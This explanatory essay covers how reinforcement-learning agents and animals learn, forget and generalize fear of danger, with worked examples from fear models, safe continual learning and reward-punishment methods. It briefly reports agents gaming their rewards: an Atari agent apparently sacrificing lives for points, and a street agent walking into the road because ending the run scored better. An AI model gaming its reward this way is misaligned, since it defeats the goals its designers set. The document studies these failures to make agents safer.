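A robot's designer must also choose whether its caution should fade or last. Suppose a robot crosses a railway track where a train hits it on one crossing in 100, and each collision loses it 1,000 points. The average loss is 10 points per crossing, so the robot shouldn't cross to gain 1 point. Suppose it learns by the simplest rule at a rate of 0.2, and a collision has just raised its estimated chance of being hit to 100%. Fifty safe crossings in a row, which have a 60% chance of happening, will still lower its expected loss to about 0.01 points, and it will then cross for almost any reward. Further training on other tasks can erase what a neural network has learned about the danger even sooner.

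A robot that considers two possible situations does better. Suppose it starts by assuming a 50% chance that the line is closed and safe, and a 50% chance that it is in use, with the same 1% risk. After fifty safe crossings, it should put the chance that the line is closed at only 62%, because fifty safe crossings in a row are common even when trains are running. Its expected loss from crossing is still about 3.8 points, so it still avoids the track when the gain is 1 point. It would need 219 safe crossings before the trip was worth the risk.

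This robot is right to be cautious while trains are running, but its caution is mistaken if the line has closed. Since it avoids the track, it will never make the 219 crossings that would correct the mistake. It needs another source of evidence, such as a camera that can detect trains from a safe distance or an operator who tells it that the line has closed. If it stores that evidence alongside its memory of the danger, it can become cautious again as soon as a train appears, without being hit first.

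## Why do learning agents forget danger, and does a fear model stop it?

A memory of danger is useful only if it survives further learning. In animals it usually does, as in the dogs that kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. But many artificial agents learn to avoid a danger, stop encountering it, and then return to it after more training.

### How avoidance removes its own evidence

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value of each action the agent could take. It trains on small random batches from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's experiences.

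Suppose the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, and a robot has fallen downstairs 50 times while learning. After 100,000 steps without a fall, the buffer contains only safe steps, so every update fits the network to those alone. The network uses the same weights for the stairs as for the rest of the house, so these updates also change its estimates for the stairs, with no examples of falls to correct them. Eventually it may rate the stairs highly enough that the robot tries them and falls again. The new falls then enter the buffer, and the cycle repeats.

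A larger buffer only slows this down. If the robot kept all of its first 10 million steps, the 50 falls would make up one step in 200,000, and with batches of 32, a fall would appear about once in 6,250 updates. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the examples that carry it have left the buffer. An agent that stores its values in a table, with a separate entry for each state, keeps its estimate for the stairs whatever it learns about the kitchen, but tables are practical only for small problems.

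Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and dies. The solution is to go right below some point and left above it. A DQN soon learned this, but with further training it drifted to always moving right and kept dying periodically.

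The robot's forgetting differs from extinction in animals, which requires repeated evidence that the danger has passed and usually leaves the old fear in place. An animal that avoids a danger doesn't get that evidence, so it stays afraid. The robot also gets no new evidence about the stairs once it stops going there, but training overwrites its old estimate, and only another fall would restore its caution.

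### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues first published their remedy, intrinsic fear, in 2016. It adds a second neural network, the fear model, which predicts how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They call that number the fear radius. Training works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm copies the states just before it, as many as the fear radius allows, into a danger buffer. Earlier states from the same run go into a safe buffer.
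2. After every step, the algorithm trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
3. The algorithm multiplies the fear model's output by a fear factor, λ, and subtracts the result from the DQN's learning target, the number toward which it shifts its value estimate.

Leaving out discounting, the target is

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

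Here r is the reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and F(s′) is the fear model's output for that state, between 0 and 1. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Suppose the reward is 1, the next state's value is 20 and λ is 40. If the fear model's output is 0.01, the target is 20.6. If the output is 0.6, the target is −3, so the DQN learns to turn back.

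Catastrophes are rare enough for the algorithm to keep every example, and these examples fill half of each batch however old they are. The fear model also signals danger to the DQN several steps ahead, in states the agent still visits, so the agent can get a new signal to turn back without having another accident. This may explain why training the DQN more often on past catastrophes, without a fear model, brought no improvement when Lipton and colleagues tried it. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone around the catastrophe.

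The fear term changes what the agent maximizes, so it could make the agent avoid useful places. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the lost reward, assuming an accurate fear model and rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the policy learned with fear averages at most λε less reward per step than the best policy. This is because the fear penalty would lower the best policy's score by at most λε, and the policy learned with fear must score at least as well under the same penalty.

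With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the agent loses at most 0.005 points a step. With λ at 40, the bound rises to 0.4 points out of a possible 1, which is a weak guarantee. The bound therefore guarantees a small loss under a strong fear factor only if the best policy almost never goes near the danger. It also covers only lost reward, so a designer can't use it to predict how many catastrophes will remain.

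### Results in games

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, which they phased in over the first 1,000 steps. Every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs.

The Cart-Pole experiment, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, showed that a warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. An ordinary DQN never stopped dropping the pole or running off the screen. With a short fear radius, some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the failing runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20. In the better runs, the fear model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the DQN could distinguish slight danger from severe danger.

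The researchers also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, an ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fear model raised the score but left the death rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to sacrifice lives for points. The fear factor was only 0.5 in these games, which may have made the penalty too small to prevent this.

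The two simple games are the better evidence that a fear model prevents forgetting. The gain in Freeway can't be due to less forgetting, because the ordinary DQN never learned to cross. The fear model helped there by giving the agent something to learn from before it scored any points.

### Fear in self-driving cars

Researchers have since applied predicted fear to driving. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, introduced a system called SAGE in August 2026. It trains several models of how traffic will develop and calculates

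fear = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × the models' uncertainty

With β at 0.5, a predicted chance of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a fear of 0.4. A driving program's fear can therefore be high just because a situation is unfamiliar. SAGE maximizes reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep average fear below a set limit. If fear passes a threshold at any moment, an expert (a person or another program) takes over, and the driving program learns from what the expert did. The threshold falls when the models have recently predicted badly, so the expert steps in sooner on unfamiliar roads.

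Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 recorded traffic scenes that it hadn't trained on. They also made adversarial versions, in which other cars behaved more dangerously, for example by cutting in. The table shows how often the car collided:

| Method | Recorded traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier system with a fear signal | 12.4% | 29.0% |
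| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE also drove a small wheeled robot to its goal in all 80 real-world trials. In the 40 trials with a moving obstacle, a conventional planning program succeeded 18 times. But SAGE learned from an expert and FNI-RL didn't, so the difference between them may come more from the expert than from a better fear signal.

These tests also don't show whether SAGE retains what it learned about old dangers. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 runs on one route and then moved it to a second. Fear and expert takeovers rose immediately, and SAGE recovered faster than the programs it was compared with. But the experiment ended on the second route, so it only tested how SAGE adapts to new dangers. SAGE's models learn from a replay buffer, but half of each batch isn't reserved for dangerous states, as it was in Lipton and colleagues' method, so the fear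 signal itself could in principle fade after a long safe period.

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticize FNI-RL because its fear depends only on the current state, so it assigns the same fear to braking as to accelerating toward another car. Their system predicts several steps ahead and bases fear on what each action would lead to. When fear is high, it switches to a separate emergency policy. In simulated intersections, it succeeded more often than existing methods.

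### When the task changes

An agent can also forget a danger that is still in front of it, because it has started to learn a new task. Researchers who work on this problem, called safe continual reinforcement learning, often start from elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After each task, EWC estimates how much each weight in the network mattered to the agent's actions. During later training it adds a penalty

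½ × λ × importance × (new weight − old weight)²

summed over all the weights. In this formula λ sets how strongly the network resists change in general. Weights that mattered little can change freely, while important ones stay close to their old values.

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, tested the method on a simulated running robot that had a speed limit and repeatedly lost and regained a leg. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected harm, mostly kept to the speed limit but forgot how to run. Each time the intact robot returned, it earned 47% less reward than at the end of its previous turn. With EWC and no safety rule, the drop was 26%, but the robot violated the speed limit about 32 times as much as with CPO. Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a penalty for speeding subtracted from the reward, reduced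 the drop to 20% and kept violations slightly below CPO's.

A harder test gave a less favorable result. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then trained it on all three again. A coffee mug stood in the way each time, and harm at each step was scored as the mug's tilt in degrees.

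| Method | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 89% | 112,210 |
| EWC, no safety rule | 88% | 130,253 |
| EWC protecting mainly low-cost behavior | 79% | 126,259 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |

When the task changed from the faucet to the button, the CPO agent began knocking the mug over again, although the rule about the mug was the same. This could be partly because the arm had never practiced reaching past the mug toward a button. But violations also jumped when the agent returned to the button later, which suggests that it had forgotten. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but its arm rarely finished a task. An arm that does little is unlikely to tip a mug, so the low number of violations is weak evidence that the agent remembered the danger.

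The third method in the table was meant to preserve safety by protecting the weights that matter most for safe actions. When it calculated importance, it counted an action with a cost of 9 a tenth as much as an action with no cost. It was no safer than using no safety rule. Costs varied enormously between runs and tasks, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little. The method also didn't reduce speeding by the running robot. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should preserve safety constraints explicitly.

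*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) provably keeps an agent safe in an old task while it learns a new one. Before the agent starts the new task, the method calculates how far each weight can move without making the agent choose an unsafe action in the old one. After every update, it returns any weight outside that range to the nearest edge.

In a state with three safe moves and one unsafe one, if the network gives the safe moves more than 3/4 of the total probability, at least one of them has more than 1/4 and the unsafe move has less. An agent that always takes its most probable move will then take a safe one. The method checks that the safe moves' total stays above 3/4 for every combination of weights within the permitted ranges.

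Anisimov and colleagues tested the new method on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must cross ice without falling into holes. They trained ten agents on one map, retrained them on another, and tested them again on the first. Only 10% of runs on the first map were safe after ordinary retraining, compared with 60% with EWC and 100% with the new method. All the agents learned the second map perfectly. But the guarantee requires a finite set of states and a rule that marks every unsafe action, and it covers only the dangers of the first map.

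Work on real robots has weaker guarantees. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained an industrial robot arm in a simulation with widely varying physics, then let it continue learning on the real machine. They protected the important weights with EWC and cut the allowed safety penalty to a tenth of its earlier level. The arm adapted without losing its general skill. Its safety limits applied to the rotation of its joints, which the robot can measure directly.

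### Where the labels come from

A fear model needs someone to define what counts as a catastrophe. This is easy in an Atari game, because the program can detect when the player loses a life. Outside a game, a harm that nobody has labeled never enters the danger buffer, just as battery current was missing from the constraints in the *SoloParkour* experiments.

The labels are also crude, because the algorithm marks every state within the fear radius as dangerous, including those in which the agent was doing nothing wrong. A larger radius gives earlier warnings but marks more harmless states as dangerous.

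The fear model also can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must periodically hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them. Their method could stop the repetition, but the car would still have to hit a few pedestrians before the fear model learned the danger. The alternative is to give the model examples of catastrophes, much as parents warn their children about dangers.

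*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tested a fear model in a simulated street where stepping off the sidewalk ends the run without any penalty. The researchers gave the model 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of safe movement. During training, the agent lost reward whenever its recent views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. The researchers varied how close the match had to be.

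Without fear, runs lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. They lasted 129 steps with a low threshold, at which even a loose resemblance triggered fear, 135 with a medium threshold, and 108 with a very high one. The supplied examples kept agents alive longer at the low and medium thresholds, but average reward was close to zero at every setting because the agents rarely reached the goal.

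An earlier version of the method made things worse. It trained on single images instead of sequences, and its fear signal penalized the agent constantly. Runs lasted only 61 steps because the agent scored better by walking into the road, which ended the run. Negative rewards under a termination signal create the same incentive.

### When the danger has gone

A fear model that never forgets can also preserve a fear that is no longer justified. Suppose a robot's danger buffer contains 100 states, all on the landing at the top of the stairs. The owner then fits a gate, and the robot crosses the landing 1,000 times without falling. If the safe buffer holds 100,000 states, these crossings make up 1% of it. The fear model's training batches draw half their examples from each buffer, so 50% of the examples label the landing dangerous and only 0.5% label it safe. A model that fits those batches perfectly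 estimates the danger at 50/50.5, or 99%. If every visit to the landing counted equally, the estimate would be 100/1,100, or about 9%.

The even split between the two buffers protects the memory of danger, but it also makes that memory very hard to correct. The fear model overstates any rare danger, so its output isn't a true probability of catastrophe. A robot that afraid of the landing would avoid it rather than cross it 1,000 times.

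Labels that mark something as safe can also become wrong. A speed that was safe with new brakes may be dangerous once they have worn, but the safe buffer still contains the old examples. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, therefore recommends checking old safety labels against the robot's current behavior and sensors.

As at the railway track, it is safer for the owner to keep the 100 dangerous examples from the landing and add the new evidence than to delete the old examples. If examples in which the camera can see the gate have enough weight in training, the fear model could learn that the landing is dangerous only when the gate is missing.

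## How far should a learned danger spread to new situations?

A robot that has learned to avoid a stair landing without a gate may later work in another house, where the stairs have carpet, bright lighting or glass steps. No new situation exactly matches an old one, so an agent needs a way to tell which differences matter. Animals judge this largely by how similar the new situation is to the old one.

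### Fear weakens with distance from the trained cue

An animal usually responds most strongly to the cue it learned about, and less strongly to new cues the more they differ from it. Psychologists call this pattern a generalization gradient. *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients* describes an early example that did not involve fear. Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key of one color, and the birds then pecked keys of other colors more often the closer those colors were to the original.

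*Complementary stable and dynamic prelimbic ensembles encode learned threat value* (Normandin, Ogallar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gradient for fear. Twenty-seven mice received a mild shock with a 15-kilohertz tone and no shock with a 3-kilohertz tone. The next day, they also feared new tones between the two. Two weeks later, and again after a month, their fear had narrowed to 15 kilohertz and the nearest new tone, 11 kilohertz. Another 22 mice received shocks with the 3-kilohertz tone instead, and froze less at the nearest new tone, 7 kilohertz, than at 3 kilohertz.

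The nearest new tone was 4 kilohertz away for both groups. But pitch depends on the ratio between frequencies, so 11 and 15 kilohertz are only 0.45 octaves apart, while 3 and 7 kilohertz are 1.22 octaves apart. The fear spread further between the tones that sounded more alike. Repeated testing, in which the mice heard every tone without a shock, may have helped limit how far the fear spread.

People's fear can spread further than their conscious expectation of danger. In *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, Norrholm, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) directed a blast of air at the throats of 43 volunteers during a 500-hertz tone but never during a 4,000-hertz tone. The next day, they measured how hard the volunteers blinked at a sudden loud noise. The startle was about as strong during tones one octave from the danger tone as during the danger tone,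 and clearly weaker two octaves away. Yet when the volunteers rated whether a blast was coming, they distinguished even the neighboring tones from the danger tone. In a second experiment, with 34 people and a danger tone of 4,000 hertz, the startle didn't spread even one octave, so distance in octaves alone can't predict how far fear will spread.

The gradient also depends on inhibition in the brain. Bakir, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of fear learning is shaped by inhibitory sensory processing in mice*, gave mice shocks in a chamber with a particular odor. The mice later feared that odor most, a chemically similar one less, and a dissimilar one least. When the researchers used a drug to block one type of inhibitory receptor in the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells, the mice feared all three odors equally. The drug caused no fear in mice that hadn't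 learned to connect an odor with shocks.

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that gradients result from uncertainty about how widely a danger extends. An animal that gets sick from a red berry can't tell whether only that kind is poisonous or whether all reddish berries are. An orange berry is poisonous only if the dangerous group is fairly large, and a yellow one only if the group is even larger, so the estimated danger falls as the color gets further from red. Under fairly general assumptions, it falls by a roughly constant fraction with each step away from red.

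### The smoke detector principle

Whether an animal should flee also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a rule for a response that provides complete protection:

respond if probability of harm > cost of responding / cost of the harm

If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as the response that prevents it, the animal should respond whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.001. At that threshold, it has 999 false alarms for each real one, and the 1,000 responses together are as bad as suffering the harm once. In Nesse's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion.

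Together with a gradient, this rule determines how far avoidance should spread. Suppose the estimated chance of harm is 0.9 at the trained cue and halves with each step away from it. If a response costs 1:

| Cost of the harm | Threshold | Avoidance should spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 steps |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 steps |

Worse harms justify wider avoidance, but a harm ten times as bad justifies only three more steps. Mice also tend to avoid more widely after worse harms. In *Safety Signals Enable Single-Session Active Avoidance Paradigm and Expose Threat Generalization*, researchers trained groups of mice with shocks of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 milliamps, and the group with the strongest shocks also began to avoid a neutral tone.

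### When alarms are costly or ignored

The threshold rises with the penalty for a false alarm. Suppose the penalty for stopping a delivery robot is 50 instead of 1, and the penalty for the harm is still 1,000. The robot should then stop only if the probability of harm exceeds 0.05. At that threshold, there are 19 false alarms for each correct alarm. If stopping prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 0.1.

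Frequent alarms can also do harm that a single alarm doesn't. *The evolution of personality disorders* points out that an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with everything else the animal does and damages its body in the long run. Repeated alarms may also make the next one more likely. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, suggest that a lower pain threshold after repeated injuries is useful protection in a dangerous environment but risks a feedback loop in which pain causes more pain. A robot that became more cautious after every alarm, real or false, could get caught in a similar loop and stop moving permanently.

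A human operator who gets too many alarms may start to ignore them. Suppose a sensitive detector catches 99% of dangers but goes off so often that the operator acts on only 10% of its alarms. It would prevent about 10% of the harm. A less sensitive detector that catches 80% of dangers would prevent 72% if the operator acted on 90% of its alarms. Animals can't ignore their own fear so easily, because it triggers defensive responses directly. A designer could connect the detector directly to the robot's brakes, but then every false alarm would stop the robot.

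Better information makes this trade-off easier. Nesse explains that when the signs of danger overlap less with the signs of safety, an animal can get the same protection with fewer false alarms.

### Wider gradients in anxiety disorders

Fear often spreads further in people with anxiety disorders. Cooper, van Dis and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders*, combined 16 studies and found more generalization in 439 people with such disorders than in 428 comparison participants. According to *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*, healthy people's fear drops steeply as the cue becomes less like the dangerous one, while in patients with panic disorder or generalized anxiety disorder it declines gradually, in roughly a straight line.

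Not every group with anxiety shows this pattern. *Fear Generalization in Adolescent Anxiety Disorders* cites a study of patients aged 10 to 17 whose gradients had the same shape as those of healthy adolescents, although the patients were more afraid of every cue, including the safe one. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* (Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues, 2025) found no relation between how far fear spread and how anxious people generally were in groups of 1,175 and 256 healthy people. But the skin-response measures were unreliable for individuals, which could have hidden a weak relation. The comparisons with patients can't show whether wide gradients cause anxiety or result from it.

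### Prepared fears and fears learned from others

Animals learn some dangers faster than others, which psychologists call preparedness. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavored water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that became ill afterwards avoided the flavor, while rats that received shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Natural selection probably favored this bias because food is a common cause of illness and flashing lights aren't.

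Animals can also learn a fear by watching others. In experiments that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989, monkeys raised in a laboratory watched videos edited so that other monkeys seemed afraid of either a toy snake or flowers. The viewers became afraid of snakes but not of flowers, so preparedness affected what they could learn by watching. Evidence for preparedness in people is more mixed, because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fear of snake pictures is harder to extinguish than other learned fears.

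Learning from others protects an animal from dangers that might kill it on the first encounter, but it can also pass on mistakes. Sanchez and colleagues, who tested the simulated street with a dangerous road, cite evidence that people can acquire a fear from others even when they know the cue is harmless.

### What a danger predictor does with unfamiliar inputs

A neural network that predicts danger doesn't necessarily produce a gradient centered on the harms in its training data. It learns to separate the dangerous examples from the safe ones by whatever features work, and then applies the same features to everything else. Suppose a robot judges danger only by the brightness of the floor ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, drops had a brightness of 0.2 and carpets 0.6, and the predictor learned the formula

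danger = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (0.4 − brightness)))

The formula gives 0.98 for the drops and 0.02 for the carpets. But for a sunlit stairwell with a brightness of 0.9, it gives 0.00005. The predictor rates this drop as safer than any carpet in its training data, so the robot would drive over the edge even with an alarm threshold of 0.001. For a harmless black rug with a brightness of 0.1, the formula gives 0.998, so the robot would not cross it.

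Real predictors use many more features but can fail in the same way. The smoke detector principle requires an accurate probability of harm, and predictors may be least accurate in new situations. More varied training data can help. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) recommends that an agent explore diverse situations, including unsafe ones, before it learns new tasks. Designers can also train several predictors separately. Their outputs often differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the agent can treat that difference as a sign of danger, much as the SAGE driving system adds uncertainty to its fear signal.

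### Teaching a machine fear from examples

In the simulated street, the agent could see only part of its surroundings at a time. The fear signal that Sanchez and colleagues gave it works as follows:

1. A neural network converts the agent's last three views into a list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with its memory of the dangerous and safe example sequences. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
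3. From this comparison, it calculates a probability that the agent's movement belongs to the dangerous kind.
4. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent loses reward in proportion to it.

The threshold controls how far the fear spreads. A movement with a probability of 0.5 brings a penalty when the threshold is 0.25 but not when it is 0.60. Sanchez and colleagues expected the agent to survive longest at the lowest threshold, but it survived about as long at the medium one. They compare the low-threshold agent to people with generalized anxiety, but the evidence for this comparison is weak because they tested each setting in only five training runs.

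The researchers attribute the agent's near-zero reward partly to their learning algorithm, which explores poorly. An existing method that starts with a good policy for the task earned an average of 0.77. The memory and the agent also process images with separate networks, so two views that are similar in one network may be different in the other.

The experiment shows that a few examples can make an agent avoid other approaches to the same road. The example sequences came from the same simulated street as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fear would carry over to a road that looks different.

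### Learning to stay safe before exploring

Hikers rarely fall on an unfamiliar trail, because the balance they learned elsewhere works there too. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) apply this idea to machines in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They first train a safety policy to bring the machine back to a stable state, then keep that policy fixed while they train another policy to reach goals.

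During this later training, the system estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to restore stability, based on the worst 10% of likely outcomes. In one test, a simulated cart had to balance a pole while moving to different positions. The safety policy took over when the estimate rose above 70 steps and returned control when it fell below 30.

In 12 training runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart made at most 27 mistakes per run, such as leaving the track or letting the pole tip too far. A simulated drone made at most 7 in a million steps. Some runs had no mistakes. An ordinary learning method made far more. But the cart reached its goal only about 70% of the time, compared with 98% for the ordinary method, partly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the ends of the track. When the researchers lowered the upper threshold to 30 steps as well, the cart made no mistakes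 but reached even fewer goals.

The method assumes that the machine's physics is the same everywhere. A robot that learned to balance on a dry floor may fall on ice, and a drone that learned in still air may crash in the wind beside a tall building. The experiments did not test transfer to a new region, because the simulator could start the cart or drone anywhere in its space while the safety policy was learning.

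The estimate of safety can also spread too far. The safety policy might need 60 steps to recover from a state just before the point of no return. Because a neural network's output tends to change smoothly, the network may also predict about 60 steps for a state just past that point, where recovery is impossible. The researchers therefore added a separate estimate of how close the machine will come to a limit, such as the end of the track.

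All of the cart's remaining mistakes happened after the safety policy took over, so it must have taken over too late. In a typical failure, the separately trained estimators disagreed strongly beforehand, probably because the search for goals had brought the cart into states that the safety policy had rarely practiced. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching sooner when the estimators disagree like this.

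### Which features suit a software agent?

Robots face some of animals' oldest dangers, such as falls and collisions. A software agent that manages files or payments doesn't, so a fear of snakes or heights would be useless to it. It can still benefit from starting out with some built-in caution, but the designer has to fit that caution to its work, for example by making the agent wary of deleting data or sending money. Even people's inherited defenses can be out of date. *Evolutionary psychiatry* attributes much unnecessary suffering to defenses that evolved when life was more dangerous.

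A software agent also rarely needs an all-or-nothing response such as panic. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes an impala that hears a noise behind a bush and may not have time to find out whether it is a lion. A program about to delete a folder can usually wait, so it can match its response to the risk, making a backup if the risk is slight and asking its owner if it is greater. Most false alarms would then do little harm, as long as the program doesn't ask so often that the owner starts to approve everything without reading it.

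Learning from others is useful for software too, because an agent can learn about a harm without causing it, and designers can give the same accident records to many agents. But those agents would also learn any errors in the records. Sanchez and colleagues' theory includes a number for how much the agent trusts each source, which they set to complete trust in their experiment. A designer who collected warnings from many users would need to set it lower for some users.

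Animals judge whether a new situation is dangerous partly by how it looks or sounds, but this is less suitable for software agents. The commands to delete a test database and a company's live database may differ by only one word. In language models, training on one narrow task can also change behavior on unrelated ones. A danger predictor for a software agent should therefore compare actions by their consequences, including whether anyone can undo them.

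## Is an agent safer when punishment is learned separately from reward?

An agent that has recognized a danger still has to weigh it against the expected reward. Animals seem to use both a Pavlovian system, which produces fixed responses such as freezing, and an instrumental system, which learns which actions lead to reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has only an instrumental system, and it treats punishments as negative rewards.

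### When the two systems disagree

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less, or stops, when it hears a tone that predicts a shock. It does this even when pressing has no effect on the shock, so it loses food without becoming any safer. Psychologists call this conditioned suppression. It is an example of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue that the animal learned about separately changes how hard it works for a reward.

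Pavlovian responses can be counterproductive. Pigeons peck at a lit key that predicts food, and many keep pecking even when every peck cancels the food. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 25% of rats failed to avoid a shock because they froze at the warning signal when they needed to move.

A system that makes such mistakes presumably has some advantage that makes up for them. It may keep information about harm that is lost when rewards and punishments are combined into a single total.

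### What a single total hides

*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) gives an example. If a robot gets a reward of 100 and a punishment of 90 at the same moment, its learning algorithm receives only the sum, +10, which is the same signal it would receive for a reward of 10 with no harm.

Adding up rewards over time has a similar effect. Suppose a reckless robot loses 50 points to damage early and earns 200 later, while a careful one earns 120 with no damage. The reckless robot finishes 30 points ahead. That comparison is fair if someone can repair the damage, but if the damage might have destroyed the robot, the total doesn't show how close it came to earning nothing.

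Q-learning, the method on which DQNs are based, also tends to ignore nearby dangers because it values each state by the best action available there. Suppose a robot loses 10 points if it drives off a ledge, and no other reward is nearby. One step from the ledge, the best action is to turn back, so that position has a value of 0. From two steps away, moving closer therefore has the same value as moving away.

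Suppose the learner instead assumes it will take the worst action at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the position one step from the ledge is worth −10, two steps away −9, and three steps away −8.1. From two steps away, moving closer is worth −9 and moving away about −7.3, so the robot has a reason to retreat early. This makes it safer if it sometimes slips or tries random actions. A robot that never did either wouldn't need to retreat early, because it could always turn back at the last step.

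### MaxPain and its successors

Elfwing and Seymour's *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017) introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that learns reward and punishment separately. One learner predicts rewards by assuming the agent will take the best action at every later step, and another predicts punishments by assuming it will take the worst. The agent scales the two predictions and combines them only when it chooses an action. Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In both, the agent learned faster and behaved much more safely early in training.

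The worst-case learner can also make an agent too cautious, because it counts mistakes that the agent would never make. A robot that can follow a narrow bridge perfectly still rates every step as severely dangerous, because it could drive off the side. Whether the robot crosses then depends on how much weight it gives to punishment.

Deep MaxPain replaced the original learners with neural networks. But an agent that avoids harm gives its punishment learner few examples of harm. Wang and Uchibe (2024) therefore used two replay buffers in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*. Their method sends an action to the punishment learner's buffer if an agent seeking pain would be more likely to take it than one seeking reward. The danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues similarly sets aside the moments before a catastrophe.

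In these systems, the two learners affect each other only through the actions that the agent takes. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, linked them during learning. The reward-seeking policy now starts from the preferences of the pain-avoiding one:

new probability of an action ∝ pain-avoiding probability × exp(η × reward value)

Here η sets how strongly reward counts, and the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy gives a risky shortcut a probability of 0.1 and the long way round 0.9. If the reward term favors the shortcut by a factor of 3, the two products are 0.3 and 0.9, so the agent takes the shortcut 25% of the time. If the factor is 20, it takes the shortcut 69% of the time, so enough reward can still outweigh the caution.

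Linking the learners also let reward-seeking interfere with learning about harm. In a grid world, the policies became overconfident early in training, so information about punishment hardly spread and the agent took dangerous shortcuts. Adding random choices to each policy when it guided the other learner reduced the problem.

Wang and Uchibe tested the new method on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot gained 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. A DQN took the longest routes and collided most often. Soft Q-learning, which makes an agent's choices less extreme, reduced collisions but led to long routes. The 2024 method found efficient routes, but its collision rate varied widely in the hardest maze. The new method had steadier collision rates and routes of competitive length, though it learned slightly more slowly at first.

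The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for these experiments but took the settings for the soft Q-learning and 2024 methods from earlier work. They also didn't try a DQN with a larger collision penalty, which might have been safer too. Wang and Uchibe explain that safe reinforcement learning usually tries to prevent failures, whereas their method learns from them.

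### A damage signal without a penalty

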